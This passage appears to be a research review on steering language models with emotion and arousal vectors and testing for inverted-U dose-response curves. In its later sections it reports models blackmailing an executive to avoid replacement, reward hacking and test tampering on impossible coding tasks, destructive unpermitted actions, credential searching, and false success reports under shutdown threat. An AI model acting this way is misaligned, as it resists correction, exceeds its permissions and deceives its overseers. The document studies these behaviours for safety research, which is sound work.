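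Easterbrook proposed in 1959 that strong emotion narrows the range of cues that a person or animal uses, which would explain why task difficulty should matter. The narrowing improves performance on a task that needs only one cue, because it shuts out distractions, but on a task that needs many cues it also shuts out some of the necessary ones. For example, witnesses to an armed robbery often remember the gun well but might do badly if they had to keep track of everyone in the room.

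Diamond and colleagues also propose an explanation based on the brain. Stress blocks long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons) in the prefrontal cortex, which people need for working memory, multitasking and complicated decisions. In the hippocampus and amygdala, which matter more for emotional memory, stress can either strengthen or weaken it. Strong emotion might therefore leave a vivid memory of an event but make a person worse at planning how to respond. They describe this part of their argument as speculation.

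Easterbrook's theory also makes difficulty a little less subjective, because a researcher can estimate how many cues a task requires before seeing any results. The timing of stress matters too. *Stress time-dependently influences the acquisition and retrieval of unrelated information* presents a later version of Diamond and colleagues' theory, in which stress close to learning improves long-term memory, but stress well before learning, or just before recall, impairs it. Under this theory, the same dose on the same task can help or harm depending on when it occurs.

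An artificial network can show the interaction too. Sörensen and colleagues (2022), in *Arousal state affects perceptual decision-making by modulating hierarchical sensory processing*, added a global gain, which amplifies activity throughout the network, to a deep image classifier. Performance peaked at medium gain on hard tasks and at higher gain on easy ones. This shows that signal processing alone can produce the original law's pattern, without hormones or fear. It doesn't predict the result of a steering sweep, because gain amplifies whatever the network is already computing, whereas steering adds one direction.

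### How the curve can fit any result

When a study compares only two levels of stress, a single inverted-U curve is consistent with performance rising, falling or staying the same.

Beerendonk and colleagues found that atomoxetine improved accuracy on some tasks, although by their own account the Yerkes-Dodson law would predict the opposite. They suggest that the men had been slightly under-aroused on the placebo. On the same curve, the declines in most of the job-stress studies would fall to the right of the peak, and a flat result would fall near it. In *A decrease in physiological arousal accompanied by stable behavioral performance reflects task habituation*, arousal fell over a test session while recall stayed level, and the researchers concluded that their participants were within the optimal part of the curve.

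Any of these explanations may be correct, but the opposite result would have had an equally good explanation in each case, so none of the three results is evidence for the curve.

Testing more doses helps, and it is possible to count by how much. Rank the scores from worst to best and ignore ties. With n doses there are n! possible orders. In an order with a single peak, the lowest score has to be at one end of the dose range, the next lowest at one end of what remains, and so on. That makes two choices at every step until one score is left, or 2ⁿ⁻¹ orders in total. (These include steady rises and falls, which have their peak at one end.)

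| Doses | Possible orders | Orders with one peak anywhere | Orders with the peak at the middle dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 6 |

Two doses rule out nothing. Five doses rule out 104 of the 120 orders, and a researcher who names the middle dose as the peak beforehand rules out 114. A prediction that could so easily have failed is worth something when it succeeds. (Real scores are noisy, so the order alone is not enough, and the claim that a curve turns needs a statistical test.)

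The counting works only if the researcher knows which conditions involved more arousal. Without an independent measure, a defender of the law can rearrange the conditions afterwards, and any five scores can be arranged to form a single peak. If the researcher has also sorted the tasks by difficulty beforehand, the original law makes the risky prediction that performance will peak at a lower dose on the hard tasks.

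A good test therefore measures the state separately from performance, uses doses on both sides of a peak predicted in advance, and deliberately varies task difficulty. Broadhurst set the dose and varied difficulty, but inferred motivation from the time under water. The bicycle experiment had a measured dose and a predicted inverted U, but only one task. The pupil studies had an excellent range of readings, but difficulty was fixed. Someone steering a language model can meet all these conditions more easily, since a model will do the same easy and hard problems at every dose without getting tired.

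### What to expect from a new system

*A Multiple-Well Framework for Human Perceptual Decision-Making* states the law cautiously, saying that its exact shape is still debated but that most researchers agree people perform best somewhere in an intermediate "working range" of arousal. This is a reasonable belief about people, who do most tasks badly when very drowsy or panicked. A steered model would also perform best in an intermediate range, if only because large doses damage the output.

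The more specific claim is that performance rises to a peak at moderate arousal and then declines. It has good support for human perceptual decisions when researchers measure arousal by pupil size, and some support for reaction times during exercise and for certain kinds of discrimination learning in animals. In simple conditioning, learning improves as arousal increases and then levels off. In most studies of job stress, performance declines as stress increases. None of these studies measured rule-breaking or lying.

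Even for task quality, an inverted U is only one of several possible curves. The peaks found in humans depend on the task, the measure and, in the atomoxetine experiment, that day's baseline. There is no reason to assume that whatever causes these peaks also exists in a language model, so researchers should begin a sweep without assuming a shape and test enough doses to distinguish the possible curves.

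## Choosing the feature and stating the dose

Before running a sweep, a researcher must choose which vector to add and how to express the amount. Published studies make these choices so differently that a strength of 0.45 in one is not necessarily a bigger dose than 0.05 in another. Two vectors called "desperate" may also represent different things, because each depends on the texts used to derive it and on what the researcher subtracted.

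### Ways of getting the vector

The best-documented vectors for pressure-related states are the story averages that Sofroniew and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the story-writing model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a story about desperation had to convey it through, say, a bounced rent check. This makes the vector less likely to merely detect the word. They averaged activations from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They also removed enough directions to account for half of the variation in a set of emotionless dialogues. This made readings less noisy, but the main findings hold without it, so a smaller project can probably skip the step.

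What to subtract probably matters more. Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the mean of all 171 emotions, so their vectors sum to zero and some pairs must point in opposing directions. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, subtracted the average for neutral text instead, so every vector keeps whatever separates emotional text from neutral text. Even "happy" and "sad" then pointed partly the same way, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.32 (1 means identical directions, 0 a right angle, and −1 opposite directions). Jeong suggests that small models may represent emotions differently from large ones, but the different baseline could account for some of this. Adding a "desperate" vector computed this way also makes the model more emotional in general.

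The source of the texts matters too. Jeong compared vectors from stories a model wrote with vectors from passages it only read, and the vectors from the stories separated the emotions better in all seven comparisons. The comparison is confounded because Jeong used ten stories but three passages per emotion and took readings at different points in the text. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, a study of two open-weight models, used two sets of model-written stories and found that the match with human arousal ratings depended on the set.

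Contrasting prompts take less work, and can also help pick out features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a few active parts at a time, and many of its parts each respond to one recognisable thing. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, call their version of this method E-STEER. They gave the model pairs of prompts with the same task but different emotional labels, took the 50 SAE features whose activation differed most, and kept those that differed consistently. They did this separately for valence, arousal and dominance (a sense of being in control). When they swapped in random features as a check, the variation in performance on logic problems fell by 71 per cent, so the chosen features do matter to the outcome, though they might partly represent the wording of the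 labels rather than the states. PolyU's *Journal Paper Published* announces a similar dictionary of emotion features for Gemma and Llama models, which its developers used to steer the emotional tone of the output.

The remaining method fits an axis to ratings. Sun and colleagues, in their valence-arousal study, started with vectors for 27 emotions, derived from about 211,000 labelled texts. They asked the model to rate each emotion word for valence and arousal, then used ridge regression, a form of line-fitting that discourages extreme weights, to find the directions that best reproduced the ratings. They made the two axes perpendicular so that moving along one should not change the other.

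An arousal axis seems better suited to testing the Yerkes-Dodson law than a "desperate" vector, which also changes valence, but arousal is harder to recover than valence. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sun and colleagues' fitted axes correlated with the model's own ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. When they projected 44,728 single words onto the axes, the correlations with human ratings were 0.71 and 0.23, though they point out that arousal depends on context, which single words lack. In Sonnet, the two main directions of variation among the emotion vectors correlated with human valence and arousal ratings at 0.81 and 0.66. In *Gemotions*, a replication of the Sonnet work on Google's Gemma 4 31B, the second direction was not quite arousal, since it ran from serene and nostalgic to stubborn and vindictive.

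The list of emotions also limits an arousal axis. Of the 27 emotions, only sadness and disappointment received negative arousal ratings, and neither "calm" nor "desperate" was on the list. Steering a model down this axis may therefore not make it calmer in the way Sofroniew and colleagues' "calm" vector does.

### Checking that the vector matches its name

The quickest check is to project the vector onto the model's output vocabulary and see which tokens it directly makes more likely. In Sonnet, the "desperate" vector promotes tokens such as "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt" and demotes "pleased" and "enjoying", while the "calm" vector promotes "relax" and demotes "desperate". Hong (2026) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* and found the emotion's own word among the top 20 tokens for 57 of 171 vectors. An earlier count found only 9 because it missed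 versions of the word that begin with a space. A poor score may therefore be due to how the model splits words into tokens.

A better check uses situations that imply an emotion without naming it. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve, including a user who has been out of work for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice ("desperate") and one who is watching the rain with a cup of tea ("calm"). They measured the emotion vectors just before the model's reply, and the matching vector generally responded strongly. In Hong's replication, the intended emotion ranked first among the twelve in nine cases. But a scenario that avoids the word "desperate" can still contain many words that often appear near it.

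Changing only a number avoids this problem. Sofroniew and colleagues used a prompt in which a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the amount, from safe to dangerous. The "afraid" reading rose with the dose. Hong ran six such templates with four emotions each, and 19 of the 24 trends went in the expected direction.

In another version, the user feels great, has no pain left and wants more Tylenol. The "terrified" reading in the later layers was higher at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, even while the model was still reading the cheerful message. Sofroniew and colleagues take this as the model's assessment of the situation, since the user expresses no terror. The checks show that the vector responds to meaning, but not whether it represents somebody's fear or simply danger.

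The Sonnet vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state belonging to the Assistant, the character the model plays in conversation. A researcher who adds the "desperate" vector throughout a long task therefore holds constant a representation that would normally come and go.

The checks also don't show that a result is specific to one emotion. In *Gemotions*, "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.97, so an effect of one is almost certainly an effect of the other. All of these checks only read the vector, while a sweep adds it to the model's activations. Hong's Llama vectors did well on the reading tests but mostly failed the steering test described below.

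### Units and a worked conversion

Sun and colleagues state steering strength as a raw coefficient. They used values up to 0.45 in Llama but needed values about seven times as large in two Qwen3 models to produce what they considered comparable shifts. Strengths are easier to compare as fractions of the residual stream's length, but converting published values into fractions takes some care.

In E-STEER, the user sets each emotional dimension on a scale from −10 to +10. The method gives the steering vector the same length as the current hidden state (the residual stream at that token), multiplies it by the setting δ divided by the maximum δmax, and multiplies the result by a further constant α. The dose as a fraction of the stream's length is therefore

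dose = α × δ/δmax.

E-STEER's "moderate" setting of +3 corresponds to a dose of 0.3α, while a typical dose in the Sonnet sweeps is 0.05. If α were 1, the E-STEER dose would be six times the Sonnet dose. They would match only if α were about 0.17. The paper gives no value for α, so it is unclear whether its inverted-U curves come from doses similar to those used on Sonnet.

The total dose also depends on how many layers are steered, because additions accumulate in the stream. Adding 0.02 of the stream's length at each of 24 layers, rather than at just one, could bring the total to 0.48 by the last layer, if the additions all point the same way and the stream's length stays about the same.

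| Study | Unit of strength | Layers steered | Strengths used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues, blackmail | Fraction of average stream length | Not stated in the main text | −0.1 to +0.1 |
| Sofroniew and colleagues, preferences | Fraction of average stream length | Several middle layers | 0.5 |
| Sun, Li and colleagues | Fraction of current hidden state's length, times α | One | 0.3α at a setting of +3 |
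| Sun and colleagues | Raw coefficient | All | Up to ±0.45 in Llama, ±3.0 in Qwen3 |
| Jeong | Fraction of stream length | All | 0.005 to 0.05 |
| Hong | Fraction of average stream length | One | 0.5 |

Berg and Kaiser use a scale on which 1 is the strongest coherent dose, which they call ρ. Doses on this scale must also be multiplied by ρ to convert them to fractions of the stream's length. If ρ were 0.2, for example, a dose of 0.5 on their scale would be 0.1 of the stream's length. Their scale is useful for comparing models that tolerate different amounts of steering, but readers need the value of ρ to compare the result with anyone else's.

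Even "the stream's length" can be calculated in more than one way. Berg and Kaiser use the root mean square over tokens, which gives more weight to long vectors than a plain average does. If four tokens had vectors of length 60, 60, 60 and 140, the average would be 80 and the root mean square about 87. The difference usually needs no more than a sentence in the methods section, unless a few tokens have much longer vectors than the rest.

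### The same fraction in nine small models

Models can respond very differently even when the dose is stated as a fraction. Jeong steered nine small models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Llama-3.2 (3 billion), with strengths of 0.02 to 0.03 at every layer, and measured how far the activations moved along the target emotion's vector. Jeong reports shifts from +17 (for "calm" in Llama-3.2) to +7,591 (for "happy" in Gemma-3), although the table also contains a +16. For "desperate", the shifts ranged from +32 to +5,767.

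Jeong attributes much of this spread to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to point in similar directions regardless of the text. Across 20 neutral factual sentences, the average cosine similarity was 0.686 in Llama-3.2, 0.845 in Qwen 2.5 and 0.988 in Gemma-3. The shifts under steering follow the same order, which is reasonable evidence for the explanation, but it comes from only three model families.

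Part of the spread may come from differences in activation scale. The shifts appear to be in each model's raw activation units, so a model whose residual stream has a hundred times the norm would show a hundred times the shift at the same fractional dose. Dividing each shift by the norm would remove this effect. Jeong instead divided by one minus the average similarity, which widened the spread. Gemma-3's divisor is only 0.012, so for "happy" in the chat-trained versions, the gap between Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 grows from about 190-fold to nearly 5,000-fold.

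A dose could badly damage the text even when it caused only a small shift on this measure. The base version of Llama-3.2 had the smallest shifts, but its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a language model, rose from 15 to 1,870 as the strength increased from 0.005 to 0.05. Gemma-3's perplexity fell because the model began to repeat itself, and repetition is easy to predict. So 0.05, an ordinary dose in the Sonnet sweeps, was enough to wreck the text of a small model steered at every layer.

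### Replications on Llama and Gemma

Emotion vector extraction has replicated fairly well. *Gemotions* found a valence direction at all eleven layers it examined in Gemma 4 31B. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* also recovered valence in two models, but at different depths. In Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller Gemma 4 model, valence was strong in early layers and collapsed later, while in Apertus-8B it was absent early on and emerged around the middle. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly used a layer two-thirds of the way up, and Jeong found the best separation halfway up. A researcher with a new model should therefore test several layers before choosing one.

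Steering has replicated less well. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet to choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They then added emotion vectors at a strength of 0.5 to the words describing half the activities. "Blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely followed the correlation between each vector's activation and the model's preferences before steering (r = 0.85).

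Hong used the same fractional strength on Llama 3.1 8B and got the opposite pattern (r = −0.96). Only 3 of the 35 emotions shifted the ratings in the expected direction. The effects were also tiny, at −4.6 points for "content" and +0.7 for "hostile".

Hong attributes the reversal to positive emotions making Llama reject the unsafe and unpleasant activities so firmly that the average fell. This is plausible, since an earlier run with fewer kinds of activity gave the expected direction. But the two studies also used different procedures. Hong steered a single layer and scored each preference as a probability, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues recorded a choice of A or B. Scoring by probability squeezes the ratings together, which could explain part of the difference in effect size. Llama's ratings did span a narrower range than Sonnet's, about 690 points compared with 2,500, but even as a share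 of that range, the "content" effect was about 13 times smaller than the "blissful" one.

*Gemotions* repeated the blackmail test on Gemma with a coefficient of 0.05 at one layer. Gemma blackmailed in 86 per cent of unsteered trials, 89 per cent with desperation added, 91 per cent with calm subtracted and 82 per cent with calm added. The rates fall in the expected order, but with 100 trials per condition each has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so even the widest gap could be noise. Adding 0.05 of "desperate" took Sonnet from 22 to 72 per cent, but the *Gemotions* project description leaves out what its 0.05 multiplies, so the two doses may be very different. Gemma's unsteered rate of 86 per cent also left little room for an increase.

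A good vector is of little use if the outcome can hardly change. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* tested emotion vectors with a diagnostic before using them on a German voter-advice questionnaire. Of three models, only Mistral-7B both passed the diagnostic and varied its answers enough to be informative. Qwen-2.5-7B gave locked answers to 89 per cent of the statements, and Gemma-2-9B to 95 per cent.

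### The dose delivered and the natural range

A manipulation check measures whether the intervention changed the intended state, and by how much. Without one, the horizontal axis of a dose-response curve shows only what the researcher added. For example, Sun and colleagues scored the arousal of the steered model's writing on a five-point scale. Steering arousal up at full strength raised the score by 0.50, but steering it down by the same amount lowered it by only 0.16. Their symmetrical sweep from −0.45 to +0.45 therefore produced about three times as much change on the positive side.

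Steering along their valence axis in either direction also raised arousal, by 0.49 towards positive valence and by 0.22 towards negative valence. An outcome that depended only on arousal would therefore reverse direction near the middle of a valence sweep, and a researcher who had not measured arousal might attribute the reversal to valence.

A check should report the size of the change at every dose. Sun, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the arousal they requested and the arousal that an automatic scorer measured in the model's stories. The score therefore rose almost linearly with the setting, but the full range of settings could have moved it by a tenth of a point or by several points. The scorer's ratings of individual texts also correlated only 0.55 with reference arousal ratings. They measured the 0.98 correlation on stories but ran their other sweeps on logic problems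 and agent tasks, where the same setting may change arousal by a different amount.

Scoring the text can miss a change. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Sonnet towards desperation on a coding task, it cheated more often but wrote nothing that sounded desperate. The model's internal state is therefore worth measuring too, at a layer after the steered one, because adding the vector automatically raises the reading at the steered layer. Measuring with a second vector, built from different texts, makes the test stronger.

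The internal reading also shows whether the dose is realistic. A feature's natural range is the range of values it takes without steering. Cosine similarity gives a rough estimate of this range, because a similarity of 0.08 between the residual stream and a vector means that the stream's component along the vector is 0.08 times the stream's length. Hong reports that the similarities in Sofroniew and colleagues' tests with changing numbers ranged from about −0.08 to +0.08. A dose of 0.05 is therefore about as large as the differences that ordinary prompts produce, while the 0.5 dose in the preference experiment is roughly six times the highest of those readings. This comparison is rough because the readings come from a few short prompts and steering several layers would deliver more than the nominal dose.

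A larger collection of transcripts gives a better scale for doses. For their blackmail analysis, Sofroniew and colleagues expressed each emotion reading in standard deviations from its average over more than 6,000 transcripts, and a researcher can convert doses in the same way. Suppose the stream's length is 80 and the unsteered "desperate" reading has a standard deviation of 1.5. A dose of 0.05 adds 4 to the reading, or 2.7 standard deviations, and a dose of 0.1 adds 8, or 5.3 standard deviations. If the most desperate unsteered transcript is 3.5 standard deviations above average, the smaller dose keeps a typical prompt within the range of unsteered readings and the larger one takes it well outside. A prompt that already describes an emergency would leave that range at a lower dose.

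Within the feature's natural range, a sweep tests how the model would behave if it represented more desperation, as it might during a task that keeps failing. Far beyond that range, it tests how the network handles activations that no ordinary text produces, which can be a useful stress test. But a bend that appears only at such doses is poor evidence about how the model responds to pressure in normal use. Marking the edge of the natural range on the plot lets readers see which part of the curve is relevant to normal use and which part is a stress test.

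## Measuring rule-following: blackmail, test-gaming and destructive actions

Sofroniew and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail and cheated at coding tests across a range of steering strengths. Both behaviours became more common as they steered the model toward desperation or away from calm. Anthropic later found nearly the opposite for destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, where steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the behaviour worse. Both findings may be right, because blackmail and a careless deletion are different kinds of misconduct. But the second finding needs to be explained before concluding that calmer models behave better.

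### The blackmail sweep

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns from the emails that the company is about to restrict or replace Alex, and that the chief technology officer in charge of the change is having an affair. Alex can leave the emails alone or use the affair as leverage.

Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model throughout the test at doses from −0.1 to +0.1 and counted the runs in which it resorted to blackmail. They used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it never blackmailed anyone. The table gives the percentage of runs with blackmail in the version they studied most closely, in which a newer AI system is about to replace Alex.

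| Vector | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0 | 22 | 72 |
| Calm | 66 | 22 | 0 |

Both curves are monotonic over these doses. The gap between 22% and 72% is far too wide to be noise, since the two rates would be nearly six standard errors apart even if each came from only 50 runs. With the same number of runs, 72% and 66% would be less than one standard error apart, so there is no reason to call desperation the stronger of the two. A dose of 0.05 is roughly within the feature's natural range, so the effect does not depend on extreme steering.

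Three doses can't show whether blackmail rises steadily, along an S-shaped curve or at a threshold. On the desperate curve, blackmail rises more than twice as much from 0 to +0.05 as it does from the lowest dose to 0. This doesn't establish that the rise accelerates, because blackmail was already at zero at the lowest dose, so the lower step could not have been any bigger.

The unsteered model showed a similar pattern. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six variations of the scenario and ran each 50 times. The variations that produced more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings, even before the model began its reply. This is weaker evidence than the steering results because the six prompts can differ in many other ways.

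They also tested other emotion vectors. Subtracting nervousness increased blackmail, and the model became confident and voiced few of the moral reservations it usually has even when it does blackmail. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. For each of these three vectors, the results support a direction of effect on only one side of zero (negative steering for nervousness, positive for the other two), and they don't support any particular curve shape.

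Neither valence nor arousal predicts whether an intervention raises or lowers blackmail. Desperation and sadness are both unpleasant, but desperation increased blackmail while sadness reduced it. Adding calm and removing nervousness both sound like lowering arousal, but they also had opposite effects. A single curve of blackmail against arousal, whatever its shape, would therefore fail to fit some of these results.

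### Counting every harmful alternative

Only anger steering produced a clear inverted U within the tested range, with blackmail most common at a dose of about +0.025 and less common at higher doses.

At +0.1, however, anger steering led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the officer with. Steering calm at −0.1 often had the same result. Some unsteered runs also ended this way, and they had unusually low "calm" readings. The grader did not count any of these disclosures as blackmail, although they were arguably worse.

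So the inverted U holds for blackmail but may not hold for harm in general. The fictional numbers below show how the blackmail rate and the overall rate of harm can follow different curves. Each column adds up to 100 per cent excluding the "any harmful act" row, and no run contains both harmful acts.

| Outcome (% of runs) | 0 | +0.025 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmails the officer | 22 | 40 | 31 | 12 |
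| Tells the whole company | 1 | 6 | 27 | 64 |
| **Any harmful act** | 23 | 46 | 58 | 76 |
| Does nothing harmful | 77 | 54 | 41 | 19 |
| Writes nonsense | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Total harm rises at every step in these runs, but a researcher who plotted only the first row would report that extreme anger makes the model safer.

Before the sweep, the researcher should list the target behavior and any others that would be as harmful, have the grader score each one separately, and plot the percentage of runs with at least one of them. Adding up the separate rates would count some runs twice, because a model can blackmail someone and then expose them anyway. The separate curves are still worth publishing, since readers may disagree about which harm is worse.

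Researchers won't think of every alternative in advance, so it makes sense to read a sample of the supposedly harmless runs at every dose, especially where the curve changes direction. Sofroniew and colleagues learned why the anger curve fell by reading transcripts.

### Impossible coding tasks

The second sweep used seven coding tasks with tests that no genuine solution can pass. The model could admit this or find a way to cheat. Averaged over the tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5 per cent at a "desperate" steering strength of −0.1 to about 70 per cent at +0.1. As steering towards "calm" increased, the rate fell from about 65 per cent to about 10 per cent. Both curves support a monotonic trend over the whole range.

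Sofroniew and colleagues call the first of these a fourteen-fold increase. Because the lower rate is so small, a slight change in it would alter the ratio considerably. If it had been 3 per cent instead of 5, the increase would have been 23-fold, although the difference between the two rates would have grown only from 65 to 67 percentage points.

Sofroniew and colleagues counted every trick as reward hacking, including tampering with the tests. A model that switches from one trick to another at a high dose still counts as cheating, which may be one reason these curves don't bend back as the anger curve does.

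One task was to add up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The unsteered model cheated on it in 30 per cent of runs. With +0.05 of "desperate" or −0.05 of "calm" it always cheated, and with the opposite doses it never did. The cheating rate on this task therefore went from 0 to 100 per cent within half the tested range, while the average rate across the seven tasks changed less over the full range.

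Averaging across tasks tends to smooth a curve. Suppose that each of seven tasks jumps from 0 to 100 per cent at its own threshold dose. The average would climb in seven steps of about 14 points, which could look like a steady rise. Sofroniew and colleagues also plotted the tasks separately. Most showed more cheating with more desperation or less calm, but they started from different levels. The average curve is therefore good evidence that cheating rises, but not that it rises gradually on any one task. Someone setting an alarm for a particular kind of task would need that task's own curve.

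In one transcript of the unsteered model, the "desperate" reading was low at the start of the task, rose as attempts failed, and fell once the cheating solution passed. Together with the steering results, this suggests that failure can push a model towards cheating by activating this representation. Steering at a constant dose of +0.05 shows only that the last step, from the representation to cheating, is possible.

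### Destructive actions in Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document released with the model in April, covers a different kind of rule-breaking. Anthropic's researchers collected real sessions in which the model, working as a coding agent, took a hard-to-undo action without permission, such as deleting files the user had not mentioned or changing a live database when the user had only asked for a diagnosis. They cut each transcript off just before the act, had an earlier version of the model continue from there, and recorded how often it paused to think and how often it did something destructive.

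Adding the "peaceful" or "relaxed" vector made the model pause less often and take destructive actions more often. Adding "frustration" or "paranoia" had the opposite effect, as did adding vectors for personality traits such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical". The same pattern appeared without steering. Readings for positive emotions were higher, and those for negative emotions lower, before a destructive act than before a pause in a similar session. Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it stop and consider the risks.

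For each vector, the published chart shows the rate of destructive acts under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering. This is f(d) − f(−d), where f(d) is the rate at dose d. The difference leaves out the unsteered rate, f(0), so the chart cannot show whether the curve bends. In these fictional examples, two very different curves give the same difference, and a third gives a difference of zero.

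| Rates at −d, 0 and +d | f(d) − f(−d) | f(d) + f(−d) − 2f(0) | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40 | +20 | 0 | Rising |
| 20, 55, 40 | +20 | −50 | Inverted U |
| 45, 20, 45 | 0 | +50 | U |

The third column measures how much the dose-response curve bends, which can't be calculated without the unsteered rate. Anthropic's chart supports conclusions about the direction of the effect for each group of vectors, but not about the shape of the curve over any range. Vectors with a small difference may also have had large effects that cancelled out.

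### Why calm might help in one test and hurt in another

"Peaceful" and "relaxed" are presumably close to "calm", yet their results conflict with the Sonnet results. Thinking may explain part of the conflict. A model has to plan in order to blackmail someone or cheat on an impossible test, whereas Anthropic found that thinking generally made destructive acts less likely. A vector that cuts thinking short might therefore reduce planned misconduct and increase careless misconduct. But the nervousness result doesn't fit this explanation very well, because blackmail takes planning and still became more common when Sonnet was less nervous, much as destructive acts became more common when Mythos Preview was less worried.

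The timing of the steering also differed. Sofroniew and colleagues steered from the beginning, so the vector could affect how the model reacted to each failed attempt. Anthropic's researchers started from sessions in which an unsteered model was already close to causing damage, so their vectors could change only the next step.

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) takes the conflict as a sign that the vectors may represent situations rather than emotions. On this view, the model represents how few options it has left, whether anyone is watching, and whether it can undo what it does. Emotion vectors respond to such situations because people describe them in emotional language. The desperation vector would then represent running out of options. The "paranoia" and "perfectionist" vectors would both represent situations that call for care, which would explain why an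 emotion and a personality trait had the same effect.

This is a reasonable alternative, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than Peiris suggests. In one episode, Mythos Preview kept failing to prove something, and its "desperate" reading rose. The reading fell when the model settled on a trivial approach, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented a proof that was wrong. Peiris considers satisfaction with a wrong answer anomalous for an emotion, but people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong, so the episode is compatible with either view. Peiris also writes that steering with desperation changed the model's tone and not its behaviour, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model cheated more while its tone stayed the same.

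Peiris's best point is that the emotional account becomes hard to refute if every kind of misconduct gets its own emotion. The situational account has the same weakness, since a defender can always describe a new situation to fit a new result. Peiris proposes applying emotion vectors and SAE features to the same episodes, including two in which the model covered up its actions, to see whether the emotion vectors miss anything. Another useful test would be to steer one model with "calm", "peaceful", "desperate" and "frustrated", at the same doses, in both the impossible coding tasks and the destructive sessions. If the reversal persisted, the difference between the models could not be the cause.

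### A curve that falls because the model refuses

Anthropic published one full dose-response curve for Mythos Preview, using an SAE feature that its researchers labelled "unsafe and risky code". They took a session in which the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched for some it hadn't been given. They resampled the session at a series of steering doses and plotted how often the model kept searching and how often it refused to continue.

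The search became less common when the researchers steered the feature in either direction. When they suppressed it, the model didn't consider the search and tried to do the task by ordinary means. When they amplified it moderately, the model often called the task unsafe and declined to continue. The data support an inverted U over the range Anthropic plotted, with the search most common near dose zero.

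General damage probably did not cause this peak, because the search declined well before the doses at which the model's writing became incoherent, and a badly damaged model would not write clear refusals. The choice of session may have contributed, though. Anthropic picked one in which the unsteered model had misbehaved, so the rate at dose zero probably had more room to fall than to rise.

In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the misconduct, and refusals replaced it only at higher doses. Misconduct there follows an inverted U with its peak away from zero, which simple damage to the model would not explain. Anthropic describes these curves but does not plot them, so the description supports the inverted U but not an estimate of the peak's location or height.

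The anger curve falls at high doses because the model does a different kind of harm, while this one falls because the model refuses to do harm. Readers can see this because refusals are plotted alongside the search. A sweep of rule-breaking should likewise separate its harmless runs into refusals, ordinary work and incoherent text, because a developer would view each very differently.

This feature is only weakly similar to the emotion vectors, so it would be a mistake to treat it as an emotion. The ten most similar vectors are all unpleasant and highly activated, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top, but the cosine similarity is only 0.13, which means that less than 2 per cent of the feature's squared length lies along any one of them. Steering with the "enraged" vector might well produce a dose-response curve with a different shape.

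### Small open-weight models

The results from small models are less consistent. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, an independent follow-up that LessWrong rejected under its rule against AI-assisted writing, tested Google's Gemma-2-2B. In its scenarios, the model has failed a coding benchmark seven times and will be shut down if it fails again. Each scenario offers a different forbidden shortcut, such as setting a false "verified" flag, copying saved answers or sending a false report of success. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model cheated, with doses as fractions of the stream's length at one layer.

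| Shortcut | Vector | −0.15 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False flag | Calm | 28 | 26 | 33 | 22 |
| False flag | Calm and confident | 4 | 26 | 31 | 44 |
| Saved answers | Calm | 24 | 46 | 23 | 13 |
| Saved answers | Calm and confident | 0 | 46 | 4 | 8 |
| False report | Calm | – | 56 | – | 55 |
| False report | Calm and confident | – | 56 | – | 43 |

Each rate comes from 50 runs and has a standard error of up to 7 points. For the false flag, the "calm" row is flat within that noise. The "calm and confident" row rises from 4% to 26% as steering strength increases to zero, then to 44% above zero, but the evidence for the first rise is much stronger. In an earlier experiment by the same author, with different prompts, vectors and grading, the last figure was 28% instead of 44%.

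For the saved answers, both rows peak at dose zero. They share the same unsteered rate, so a fluke there would affect both, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 46 to 0 on one side and 4 on the other. Almost any steering seems to have made the model less likely to copy. Testing a random vector of the same length would show whether the effect has to do with emotion. The false-report rows have only two doses each, too few to show the shape of a curve.

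In this one model, the same pair of vectors produced a flat, rising or peaked curve, depending on the shortcut. Results were much more consistent across Sonnet's seven coding tasks. The "confident" vector comes from stories about confident people minus stories about anxious ones, so adding it is a little like removing nervousness. A shift in this direction increased cheating with the false flag here and blackmail in Sonnet, so the two models agree modestly on this point.

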